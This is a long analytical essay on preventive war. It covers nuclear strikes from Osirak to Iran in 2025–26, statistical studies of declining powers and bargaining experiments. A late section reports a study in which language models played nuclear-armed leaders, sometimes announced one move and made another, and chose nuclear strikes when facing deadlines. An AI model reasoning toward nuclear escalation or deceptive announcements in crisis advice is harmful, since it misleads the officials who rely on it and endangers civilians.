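Supporters of such strikes have a better example in Syria. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were sure that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush refused. The two governments had much the same evidence, and the one that felt more threatened attacked. Israel did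 not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let President Assad pretend that nothing important had happened, and Syria did not retaliate.

Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, writes that the raid on Al-Kibar delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. But there is little public sign that Syria built another reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. Al-Kibar was an unusually easy target because it was a single unfinished site that depended on foreign help.

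Bush was probably cautious over Syria partly because of Iraq, which he had invaded in March 2003. In October 2002 he had said that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies estimated that month that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. Less than two weeks before the invasion, international inspectors reported that they had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American investigators later established that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

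In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than outsiders knew, because the programme that followed Osirak was secret. Having missed that programme, the agencies' analysts were later too ready to believe in one that did not exist. This led to an attack based on suspicion, of the kind that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts. It is less clear how far the preventive motive explains the decision to attack. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 some officials wanted to show what happened to hostile governments. Those reasons might have been enough without any forecast about nuclear weapons.

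### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days from 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, striking three nuclear sites. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within a year, perhaps within months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

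American intelligence agencies gave a less alarming assessment. In March 2025 their director, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The two accounts could both be accurate, because Netanyahu was talking mainly about how quickly Iran could build a bomb, and the agencies about whether it had decided to. A government that expects to have too little time to react once a rival decides to build a bomb may have a preventive motive before the rival decides.

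The danger Netanyahu described was a weapon Iran did not yet have, though Israel called the attack preemptive, and so does Chellaney, who opposed it. Iran was also getting weaker in other ways. Israel had destroyed many of its air defences in October 2024 and had badly damaged Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, and Assad had fallen that December. Israeli leaders could therefore both fear a threshold shift and see an unusually good opportunity to attack. If they expected Iran to repair its defences, they also had a reason to attack before it did.

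After the June strikes, President Trump said they had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. In an early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were again negotiating, the United States and Israel launched a much larger surprise attack and killed Khamenei.

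Officials claimed self-defence against an imminent attack, but they also gave many other reasons for the new war. They said that diplomacy had failed to contain Iran's nuclear programme and missiles, and they pointed to the armed groups Iran supported and its killing of protesters in January. The Trump administration also mentioned Iran's oil. Some of the forecasts were distant, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 estimate that Iran could have a missile capable of reaching the United States by 2035 if it decided to build one. Rubio's forecast about short-range missiles was more urgent and remains the administration's clearest preventive argument.

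Trump and Netanyahu also indicated that they wanted regime change, and called on Iranians to take over their government. That goal is consistent with a preventive motive. If bombing delays the programme by only a year or two, a government that fears it must either keep bombing or replace the people who would rebuild it. But both leaders had many other reasons to want the Islamic Republic gone.

The two attacks differ on the four tests. Good public evidence shows that Israel forecast a loss of relative power before June 2025, since Netanyahu had been warning of an Iranian bomb for decades. Rubio gave his forecast when he was already defending the 2026 war. For both attacks, we lack minutes of leaders' private discussions. Alternatives existed each time, because Iran and the United States were in the middle of talks, with a sixth round due two days after Israel attacked in 2025. It is harder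 to know whether the attackers had honestly concluded that the talks would fail. The June strikes come closer to passing the fourth test, because they concentrated on the nuclear programme and are hard to explain without it. In 2026, the wish to overthrow a weakened government might have been enough to prompt the attack.

### What became of the uranium

The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms for Iran's stock of enriched uranium dates from the day the bombing began in 2025, and the agency says it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan.

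Iran has also never let IAEA inspectors see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. In November, Iran told the agency that inspection talks could not go ahead while it was under threat of attack, according to Enikos' *Ιράν* (2026).

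Supporters can point out that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power stations needed, and that it is not known to have built a bomb since the strikes. Among critics, Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, cited Osirak as an example of the risk of miscalculation, and Chellaney feared that Israel had made an Iranian bomb inevitable. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

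The word "inevitable" is too strong for this evidence, but the critics were right about inspections. Before June 2025 the IAEA could measure Iran's stockpile, and since then it has had to guess. Anyone who plans a future attack or tries to negotiate a settlement will have worse information than Israel had.

### What Fuhrmann and Kreps found

Because a few famous cases could mislead, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. Such attacks are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Several of these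 happened in wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, so they are weak evidence about why states start wars.

Three things raised the likelihood that a state would attack or consider attacking:

- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state seeking the weapon was highly autocratic.
- The two states had very different foreign policy interests.

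The estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with plausible values from about 0.9 to 4.8. Another team got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

All three factors concern what a rival might do with a bomb. They fit Levy's hypothesis about the rival's intentions and help explain why Israel attacked al-Kibar when the United States would not.

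Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states from attacking. This seems to contradict the records from 1964 and 1994, which show that officials worried a great deal about retaliation. The most likely explanation is that Fuhrmann and Kreps treat serious plans and actual attacks as the same outcome, so the American plans against China and North Korea count even though nobody carried them out. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop a government from planning an attack but still persuade it not to carry one out.

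### Why some governments held back

The damage a target could do in retaliation best distinguishes the attacks that were carried out from those that were refused. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 could do little to Israel when it attacked them. North Korea and the Soviet Union were not attacked; North Korea could shell Seoul, and the Soviet Union could overrun Western Europe even before it had a nuclear bomb. Iran is harder to explain, because it was attacked despite having a large missile force. Its missiles killed about thirty people in Israel in June 2025, far fewer than many had feared, and this may have made a second war look less dangerous than it was. The war of 2026 spread to the Gulf states and caused a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz that was still going on nine months later.

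Poor intelligence can either discourage or encourage an attack. In 1964 the Americans knew that China wanted a bomb but not where it was making the uranium, and this counted against a strike. In 2003 they did not know whether Iraq had a programme, and Bush treated the uncertainty as a reason to invade. A bomber crew has to know where the sites are beforehand, but an invading army can search for them after it arrives. Missing information therefore makes a limited strike less attractive, but it can make a larger war more attractive to a government that is frightened enough. Losing track of Iran's uranium in 2025 may have made a larger war more attractive, although no available document shows that it did.

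How fast the target can rebuild also matters, but governments have drawn opposite conclusions from similar estimates. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too short to justify the risks of attacking China. Israel has attacked for delays that may have been shorter, because its leaders think each extra year is worth having and are prepared to strike again. Reactors take a long time to replace, particularly if a foreign supplier built them. Enrichment is easier to resume because centrifuges fit into small buildings and the engineers still know how to make them. Any enriched uranium that survives the bombing shortens the work further.

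These comparisons rest on fewer than ten decisions, and the evidence is uneven. For the refusals of the 1950s and 1960s, we have secret memos in which officials argued about the drawbacks of attacking, while for Iran we have mostly leaders' public statements. When the files on the recent attacks open, they may show that some officials made arguments like Robert Johnson's against attacking and were overruled.

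## How often declining states go to war: comparisons of many cases

The nuclear cases include refusals to attack as well as attacks, but there are too few of them to give a general rate. Lists of wars cannot give one either, because they leave out declining states that stayed at peace. Suppose ten wars began when a declining state attacked a rival. Decline would be very dangerous if only twelve states declined in that period, but would hardly matter if two hundred did and the rest stayed at peace. Peaceful declines are easy to overlook because historians write more about wars. Russia, for example, fell behind Germany economically in the 1870s and 1880s and did not attack it.

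The figures leave out some cases in which rivals' preventive motive changed what a state did. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* explains that the threat of attack can deter a state from arming, in which case there is neither a power shift nor a war to count.

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee 2006) avoids part of this problem by choosing power shifts without regard to how they ended. It covers 12 pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the relative size of the two economies changed by at least 20 per cent over about a decade. The declining state started a war in six cases and the rising state did so in four. The other two shifts passed peacefully.

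These rates are high partly because Lee kept only pairs in which the declining state's planners saw the other state as their main enemy in a region. Eight of the ten wars were part of the two world wars, so they are not independent. Germany in 1914 appears both as a declining state that attacked Russia and as a rising state that attacked France and Britain.

Lee explains the pattern by the declining state's military plans. States with a plan for a quick victory, by outflanking the enemy or breaking through its lines, started a war in all five cases. States that could only hope to wear the enemy down did so in one case out of seven. Germany's fear for the Schlieffen Plan fits this explanation well, because Russia's growth threatened to ruin the plan. Lee denies that states can find a plan for quick victory whenever they want one. But a government already thinking of attacking will look harder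 for one, so the plan may partly result from the preventive motive.

### Power transitions

The oldest statistical work on the subject attributes war to the rising state. A. F. K. Organski, the founder of power transition theory, argued in 1958 that a rising challenger starts the war because it is dissatisfied with an international order that the dominant state built for its own benefit. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler tested the theory by comparing the national products of the leading powers. Major wars broke out between these powers only when one was overtaking another, and only in about half of those cases. The wars were the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and the two world wars.

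In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Levy points out that the theory's supporters have never settled when the challenger attacks. Organski first said that it attacks before overtaking the dominant state, relying on a handful of cases from the 1930s, but he and Kugler later found that it attacks afterwards. Levy thinks an early attack makes little sense for a challenger, which would probably lose and could wait instead. The dominant state is the one with a reason to attack early, and that would be a preventive war.

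Levy also objects to the choice of wars, because none of the states that fought in 1870 or 1904 was trying to replace Britain as the leading world power. He objects to national product as the measure of power too, because it is a poor measure of the strength of armies on land. With this measure, 1914 is treated as a contest between Germany and Britain, although Germany was more afraid of Russia. Researchers have seldom measured dissatisfaction, which Organski considered essential, and they disagree about how to do it.

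Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same debate, replies that its central claim is only that war becomes more likely when two states are about equally strong. Even if he is right, that would not show how often the preventive motive leads to war, because either side might start the war.

### Allison's 12 wars in 16 rivalries

Graham Allison's count, published in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, is far better known. It covers 16 rivalries since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The trap is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war between them inevitable.

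According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team took its cases from standard histories and used one reference work to settle disagreements. The team tried to include every case, which would avoid a biased sample. It acknowledged that national power has no agreed measure. Researchers at New York University who replicated the project criticised it for never formally defining a rising or a ruling power.

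Without a firm definition, the list can change. MacDougall (2017), in *Destined for War*, notes that Allison first counted 11 wars in 15 cases, then dropped one peaceful case and added another. The project's website listed 14 further candidates, seven of which had led to war. If Allison added them all, the share of cases ending in war would fall from 75 to 63 per cent.

With so few cases, other explanations fit equally well. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* sorts the same 16 rivalries by whether alliances were involved. Nine of the ten rivalries with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without them.

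The count is even less useful as a measure of preventive war, because it doesn't record who attacked or why. France in the 1520s is a fairly good example of a preventive motive, since King Francis I feared encirclement by the Habsburgs and pushed his allies to invade their lands. But in 1630 the rising power, Sweden, attacked the Habsburgs. Allison lists Japan as the rising power in 1941 and the United States as the ruling one, although Japan attacked because it expected to fall further behind.

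### Statistical tests of the motive

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War* (2003), Douglas Lemke noted that nobody had tested the preventive motive statistically across many cases. He defined it in measurable terms, then checked how often it was present when wars began and whether it made war more likely. It was often present but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. One would expect this result if many states have reason to fear decline at any given time and few of them fight.

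*Preventive war and sovereign debt (2022)* extends Lemke's study of major powers between 1816 and 1992 by adding the interest that governments paid on their debts. It links higher interest to a greater risk of war, even though expensive credit should discourage war by making it cost more. Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence may explain this, because expensive credit also makes deterrence harder to afford.

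Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson thought earlier tests had measured the wrong thing, because leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), they built a statistical model to forecast each state's future chance of winning a war. The more a state's forecast chances improved, the more likely another state was to start a war against it. This supports the preventive explanation better than Lemke's result does. However, leaders at the time may not have expected what the model forecast.

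In *Unfair Fights*, Robert Schub examined 113 episodes in which a state faced a rival with a nuclear programme, which he took as a sign that leaders could see a power shift coming. When the two states were about as evenly matched in military spending as Egypt and Iraq once were, the chance of preventive conflict was 16 per cent. It was 21 percentage points higher when the declining state was as dominant as the United States was over Iraq. Schub argues that this is because a war against a weak state brings smaller losses and has a more certain outcome.

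Schub's result contradicts power transition theory, because it implies that a rising state is in most danger while still weak. It also counts against Levy's suggestion that an overwhelmingly stronger state has less reason to hurry. These figures come from an early version of Schub's 2017 article, which reaches the same conclusion. Schub acknowledges, though, that the expected shifts are not randomly assigned. A weak state that already expects an attack from a strong one has a special reason to want a bomb, so hostility between them could cause both the programme and the attack.

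According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a study by David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison, a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons. The risk drops sharply once it has them, but not below the risk for states that never tried to build any.

### What the standard indices miss

Many studies measure power with an index from the Correlates of War project, a large collection of data on past wars. The index averages a country's share of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, total population and urban population. It is good for detecting when one economy is slowly outgrowing another, but much worse for detecting a threshold shift.

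Levy gives several examples of what the index misses. In 1904 Japan feared that the Trans-Siberian Railway, once completed, would let Russia move its army to East Asia, but the index counts a Russian soldier the same wherever he is. The index would barely have registered Egypt's Czech weapons in 1955 or Iraq's nuclear programme. Averaging also hides which kind of power worried leaders. In the mid-1930s France feared the German army most, while Britain feared the German air force.

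An index of past power does not measure what leaders expected. If a state attacks and stops its rival's growth, the shift it feared never appears in the data, and the attacker looks like a state that had nothing to fear. The same happens if leaders attack because they wrongly forecast a decline. Both errors make a real effect harder to detect, so Lemke's negative result is only weak evidence that the motive does not matter.

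Studies that rely on national product have a related limitation. Large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare, according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018), so these studies mostly cover slow shifts, for which the bargaining models usually predict a peaceful deal.

### Declining powers that cut back

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identified 18 cases of "acute relative decline" since 1870 and examined what each state did next. According to a Belfer Center brief, the term means that a great power lost its place in the ranking of the world's largest economies. Between 11 and 15 of the 18 retrenched, cutting their foreign commitments to match their reduced means. MacDonald and Parent also found that great powers in acute decline were less likely than others to start or escalate military disputes.

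*Twilight of the Titans* (2018) examines 16 cases of decline, and only two of those powers stuck to the status quo, according to The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019). In Defense One's (2018) summary of the argument, most declining powers want to stay solvent because bankruptcy could cost them their independence. Joseph Parent, who co-wrote the book, goes further in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, calling decline "one of the biggest causes of peace". He thinks declining states knew a war would end badly for them.

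MacDonald and Parent find that the speed of decline explains how far states retrench, whereas in the bargaining models a faster shift in power makes war more likely. Both findings can hold if they describe different moments, since a state that has already fallen behind may be too weak to risk war, while one that expects to fall soon can still hope to win. MacDonald and Parent's sample is better suited to studying states that have already fallen behind. A state that stopped a rival's rise by force might never lose its place in the ranking, so it would not appear among the 18 cases. The sample can also include states that lost their place to a country they had no reason to fear.

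Cutting back may be dangerous if rivals take advantage of it. In *Decline and Retrenchment*, Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012) debated whether the dangers outweigh the benefits. In *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), Joshua Shifrinson argues that rising states support a declining state if it is useful against another rival, and tend to prey on it if it is not. After 1945, the United States supported a weakened Britain because it wanted British help against the Soviet Union.

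Shifrinson, quoted in The Federalist, adds that rising states are more cautious if the declining state can still impose "significant costs" on them. A declining state with a strong army or a useful role therefore has less to fear from waiting. But this offers little reassurance to a government that also expects to lose its military advantage, as Germany's did in 1914.

Michael Beckley sees more danger in countries whose rise has stalled. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that rising powers have often become aggressive once they realised that they would not catch their rivals without drastic action. His examples include American imperialism in the late nineteenth century, the outbreak of the Second World War and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. These countries were still strong and were used to growth, so they had the means to expand and a reason to think that they had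 little time left to do it.

Beckley's argument helps explain how a state can be rising by one measure and still expect decline. But some of his examples are poor evidence of a preventive motive. The United States took colonies from Spain in 1898, when Spain was not about to overtake it. Japan's growth stalled after 1990, but Japan did not attack anyone, which suggests that a secure alliance and open markets can make a slowdown much less dangerous.

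### Britain and a rising America

The American economy overtook Britain's between 1875 and 1880. In 1861, during the American Civil War, Britain had passed up about as good a chance to stop America's rise as it was likely to get. A Union warship had stopped the British mail ship *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain prepared for war, but the Union released the envoys and the crisis passed.

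In 1895 President Grover Cleveland insisted that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration. Britain first refused and then agreed. According to Allison, whom MacDougall quotes, Britain decided in these years "to make a virtue of necessity" and gave way to the Americans.

British leaders had several reasons to accept a shift in power that would leave the United States much stronger than Britain. By 1895 Germany seemed a greater threat, and a war with the United States would have left Britain weaker against Germany. Meeting American demands also required fairly small concessions. Power transition theorists, whom Levy cites in the debate by DiCicco and colleagues, add that the United States was content with the existing order, kept out of European affairs and was a profitable place for British investment. Britain could therefore expect a stronger United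 States to leave Britain's most important interests alone.

This explanation of the British case is convincing, but generalising from it is risky, because it is easy to call a rising state satisfied once the transition has ended peacefully. A useful test would have to measure the state's satisfaction before the transition ends.

### The Rhineland in 1936

On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, a border region where the treaties of Versailles and Locarno had banned them. Hitler was rearming fast, but British leaders expected his advantage to be temporary. French generals overestimated the German force and told their government that driving it out would require mobilising the army.

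The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders also feared that even a successful attack would not make them safer. It would have punished Germany for moving troops within its own territory, and could have led to another peace that Germans regarded as illegitimate and would try to overturn. Both British and French leaders doubted that their own people would stay united behind such a war.

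If Silverstone is right, the leaders did not believe that winning would settle the dispute for good, although most of the bargaining models assume that it would. Levy considers the argument important but says it needs more evidence, both for 1936 and for other decisions. The argument also does not show that restraint was wise, since Britain and France fought a much stronger Germany three years later.

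### Whether democracies are different

Randall Schweller thinks regime type explains much of how declining states respond to rising ones. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), he claims that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. In his account, a declining democracy accommodates a rising democracy and seeks allies against a rising dictatorship. Britain fits this account, since it accommodated the United States and eventually allied with France, another democracy, against Germany.

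Levy replies that the claim is too strong. Israel was a democracy when it attacked Egypt in 1956, and he finds a preventive motive for the attack. Silverstone, in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, describes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war too. Schweller could answer that his theory concerns a leading power facing a serious challenger, and that neither Egypt nor Iraq was one. This would answer both counterexamples but leave few cases for testing the theory, because few declining great powers have been democracies.

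Levy finds it more plausible that democracy makes preventive war less likely than that it rules it out. Elected leaders are more likely than dictators to lose office after a defeat, and voters may not find a rival's new weapons frightening enough to support a war. But attitudes toward preventive war change. Truman condemned it in public, and half a century later Congress authorised the war in Iraq.

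### A rough base rate

Nobody has directly measured how often declining states start preventive wars, but the counts suggest an upper limit. Of MacDonald and Parent's 18 declining powers, between three and seven (17 to 39 per cent) did not clearly retrench. A state can fail to retrench without going to war, so probably well under a third of economically declining great powers start a war because of their decline.

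The risk is higher if the rising state is also the main enemy. In Lee's sample, half of the declining states started a war, but some of those wars had other strong causes. For example, France declared war on Prussia in 1870 after a quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne, and wounded pride was a major cause. So half is better read as an upper limit on how often the preventive motive led to war in these rivalries.

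Schub's figures put the rate of preventive conflict over a rival's nuclear programme at about one in six when the two states are evenly matched and more than one in three when the declining state is dominant. The rate for full-scale war should be lower, because these figures also include smaller conflicts. They are still a better guide to a threshold shift than the record of economic decline, because leaders facing economic decline usually had decades to adjust.

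## Experiments with people and with language models

Hostility and a coming power shift often appear together in the historical record, but a laboratory game can separate them. The experimenter decides who will grow stronger and by how much, and can randomly assign players to versions of the game that differ in only one respect. If players fight more often in one version, that difference is the likely reason. Unlike military planners, the players also know their exact odds.

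### Bargaining with a player who will grow stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley turned Fearon's model into a game for 72 students. In each round, two anonymous players divided a dollar. One proposed a split, and the other accepted or refused it. A refusal cost each player 20 cents and set off a lottery, whose winner took the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent from the second round on, which put the other player in the position of a declining state.

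The power shift was the same for all students, but the importance of the future varied. Each round had a 70 per cent chance of leading to another for half the students and a 30 per cent chance for the rest. The instructions did not mention war. After about an hour, students left with an average of $24 from the longer game or $17 from the shorter one.

Under Fearon's condition, the declining player should refuse every offer in the long game, because refusing the first offer is worth $2.13 on average, while accepting it is worth at most $1.56, even if the rival offers the whole dollar. In the short game, the declining player should accept any offer above 73 cents.

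The students moved in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. After some practice, they refused 63 per cent of first offers in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one, a gap that could be due to chance. Many refusals in the short game were reasonable, because the average offer was only 63 cents. When the offer was at least 70 cents, students refused 61 per cent of the time in the long game and 35 per cent in the short one, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

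About four in ten declining players accepted a generous offer when fighting would have paid better on average. Some may have disliked the risk, since a player who lost the lottery got nothing more from that rival. Others may not have foreseen what would happen later. For these larger offers, the gap between the two games grew with practice from 19 to 26 percentage points. Tingley also ran the long game with students on a game theory course. Students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9 per cent more likely to refuse, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

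Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) directly compared Fearon's two main explanations for war, commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference, though a laboratory study can easily miss a small effect. This supports the view that expected decline can cause fighting without any bluffing or ignorance. Quek also checked the result against Japan's decisions in 1941, which makes it more believable as an account of real governments but adds no new kind of case.

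The cost of fighting also matters. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high costs almost eliminated wars over a power shift, provided the rising player's first offer was large enough. Fighting cost only 20 cents in Tingley's game. By Fearon's reasoning, the declining player in the long game would have kept the peace only if fighting had cost more than $1.33.

### Fighting when neither side is declining

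People may also fight for the sake of the future when they do not expect to grow weaker. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a game between two equally strong rivals. Each round had a prize of 100 points, worth between $1.25 and $2.50 depending on the session. If both players chose to split it, each got half but had to spend 30 points on what amounted to arms, and the same happened in every later round. Either player could instead force a fight, which each had an even chance of winning. The fight destroyed 30 points of that round's prize, but the winner took the full prize in all later rounds and nobody had to arm again.

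A player who cares only about average winnings should fight if the chance of another round is above one in three. The table compares this prediction with what the students did.

| Chance of another round | Average points if both split | Average points if either fights | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that ended in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
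| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

The figures in the last column are so high because one player was enough to start a fight. More than a quarter of choices were to fight even when there would be no later round, so some students were confused or liked to gamble. That share more than doubled when the game could continue. Raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent made almost no further difference, although it made fighting far more profitable.

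These players had no preventive motive, because their strength would not change unless they fought. They fought to gain a permanent advantage and to stop paying for arms, as in Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence.

The result also depends on the game's assumption that a fight destroys the same amount however heavily the two sides are armed. *The Costs of Conflict* (2014), which builds on the same experiment, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if the amount destroyed depends on how heavily the two sides are armed.

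### Gambling to avoid a loss

The states in Fearon's model judge a gamble by its average result, but people often do not. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory with experiments that included a choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92 per cent of people chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. The choices were hypothetical, though 3,000 pounds was about a month's income for an Israeli family.

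Prospect theory explains this by supposing that people judge results against a reference point, usually what they have now. Each further loss hurts a little less than the one before, so people will risk a larger loss for a chance of losing nothing. A leader who expects decline may see waiting as a certain loss and war as a chance to avoid it. The theory therefore predicts that such leaders will sometimes fight even when waiting would be better on average. That might help explain why Japan attacked the United States even though its own admirals doubted it could win.

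But according to the theory, people also feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which favours caution if a war could leave a state much worse off than decline would. Which tendency is stronger depends on the size of the possible losses and on the reference point.

In laboratory experiments, the wording of the question sets the reference point, but in real decisions the reference point is hard to identify. For Japan's leaders in 1941, leaving China would have been a terrible loss compared with the empire they held that summer, but even a poor settlement might have left them no worse off than in 1936, before the war in China. A historian who infers the reference point from the decision to attack cannot then use it to explain the attack. Evidence from before the decision avoids this circularity, but Tojo's remark about the soldiers who had died in China would qualify only if he made it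 before he favoured war. The reference point is easier to identify for firms because many set explicit profit targets, and business researchers have studied whether firms below target take more risks.

### Public support for a strike

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks moved experiments on preventive force from the laboratory to opinion polls. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), they told American and British respondents about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and asked whether their own country should attack its nuclear facilities. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not.

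In the United States, about 53 per cent supported a strike on a non-democracy and about 42 per cent supported a strike on a democracy. In Britain the figures were about 34 and 21 per cent. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and thought it more immoral to attack one, but regime type had little effect on how they judged the strike's costs or chances of success. These results fit Levy's hypothesis about the rival's intentions, as does Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding on autocratic rivals.

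American support is higher than one would expect if voters found a distant weapon too abstract to fight over. However, every respondent read about a country that was going to get the bomb, so the experiment does not measure how much the power shift itself added to support. Measuring that would require some respondents to read about a similar country with no nuclear programme. Respondents also risk nothing by saying yes in a poll, and the question was about a strike on facilities, which many people may assume would not lead to further fighting.

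### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in place of people. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Every turn, each side assessed the crisis in writing, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

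In some games, a rising challenger faced a declining leading power. Payne reports that reasoning about acting before the balance shifted appeared in all of these games, and counts this as strong support for theories of power transition.

This is weak evidence, partly because at most six games used the scenario and, more importantly, because the scenario supplied much of the argument. It told the declining state that appearing weak would accelerate its decline, and told the rising state that this was its moment to challenge the established order. In one game Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The power-transition prompts that Payne prints do not contain that sentence, so it may have come from the separate instructions for the side playing the aggressor. Another scenario, about a feared first strike, did say that the window for acting was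 "closing rapidly". If a model was told that time was short, its saying so is little evidence of what it would have concluded otherwise.

Claude was also playing the rising state when it wrote that sentence, so the reasoning was closer to opportunism. A better example of a preventive motive comes from a game in which Claude wrote that it had limited time before its position deteriorated further. But the state was declining only in the game's written description. The rules did not weaken it over time, except through losses in combat. The models had probably also learned from books and articles about rising and declining powers, so their agreement with the theory does not independently confirm it.

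The games with deadlines are more informative. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In a contest over minerals, the side with more territory at the end of turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. The deadline worked much like Japan's shrinking oil reserve, because waiting meant defeat. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the deadline.

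No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. In Fearon's account, a rising state would concede a great deal, but the tournament's rules discouraged concessions because the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether a generous offer would have kept the peace.

AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The effect of the wording could still matter, because defence ministries are already exploring language models as aids to crisis decisions. An official who describes a rivalry to such a model as a closing window may get advice that assumes the window is closing.

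### From the laboratory to cabinets and boardrooms

Tingley sees no clear reason why leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way from students, and suggests that experienced people might come closer to the model's prediction. He is probably right about the direction of the response. But his students learned over 22 matches, two against each of 11 rivals, while a cabinet may face such a decision only once. Cabinet members also have to guess the odds, which the students could read on a screen.

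The difference in stakes is harder to allow for. A student who gambled badly lost a dollar or two, while a leader who starts a losing war may be overthrown or killed. That danger should encourage caution, but leaders may be less cautious because most of the harm falls on soldiers and civilians who had no say in the decision. We cannot tell from experiments with small payments to students which effect is stronger.

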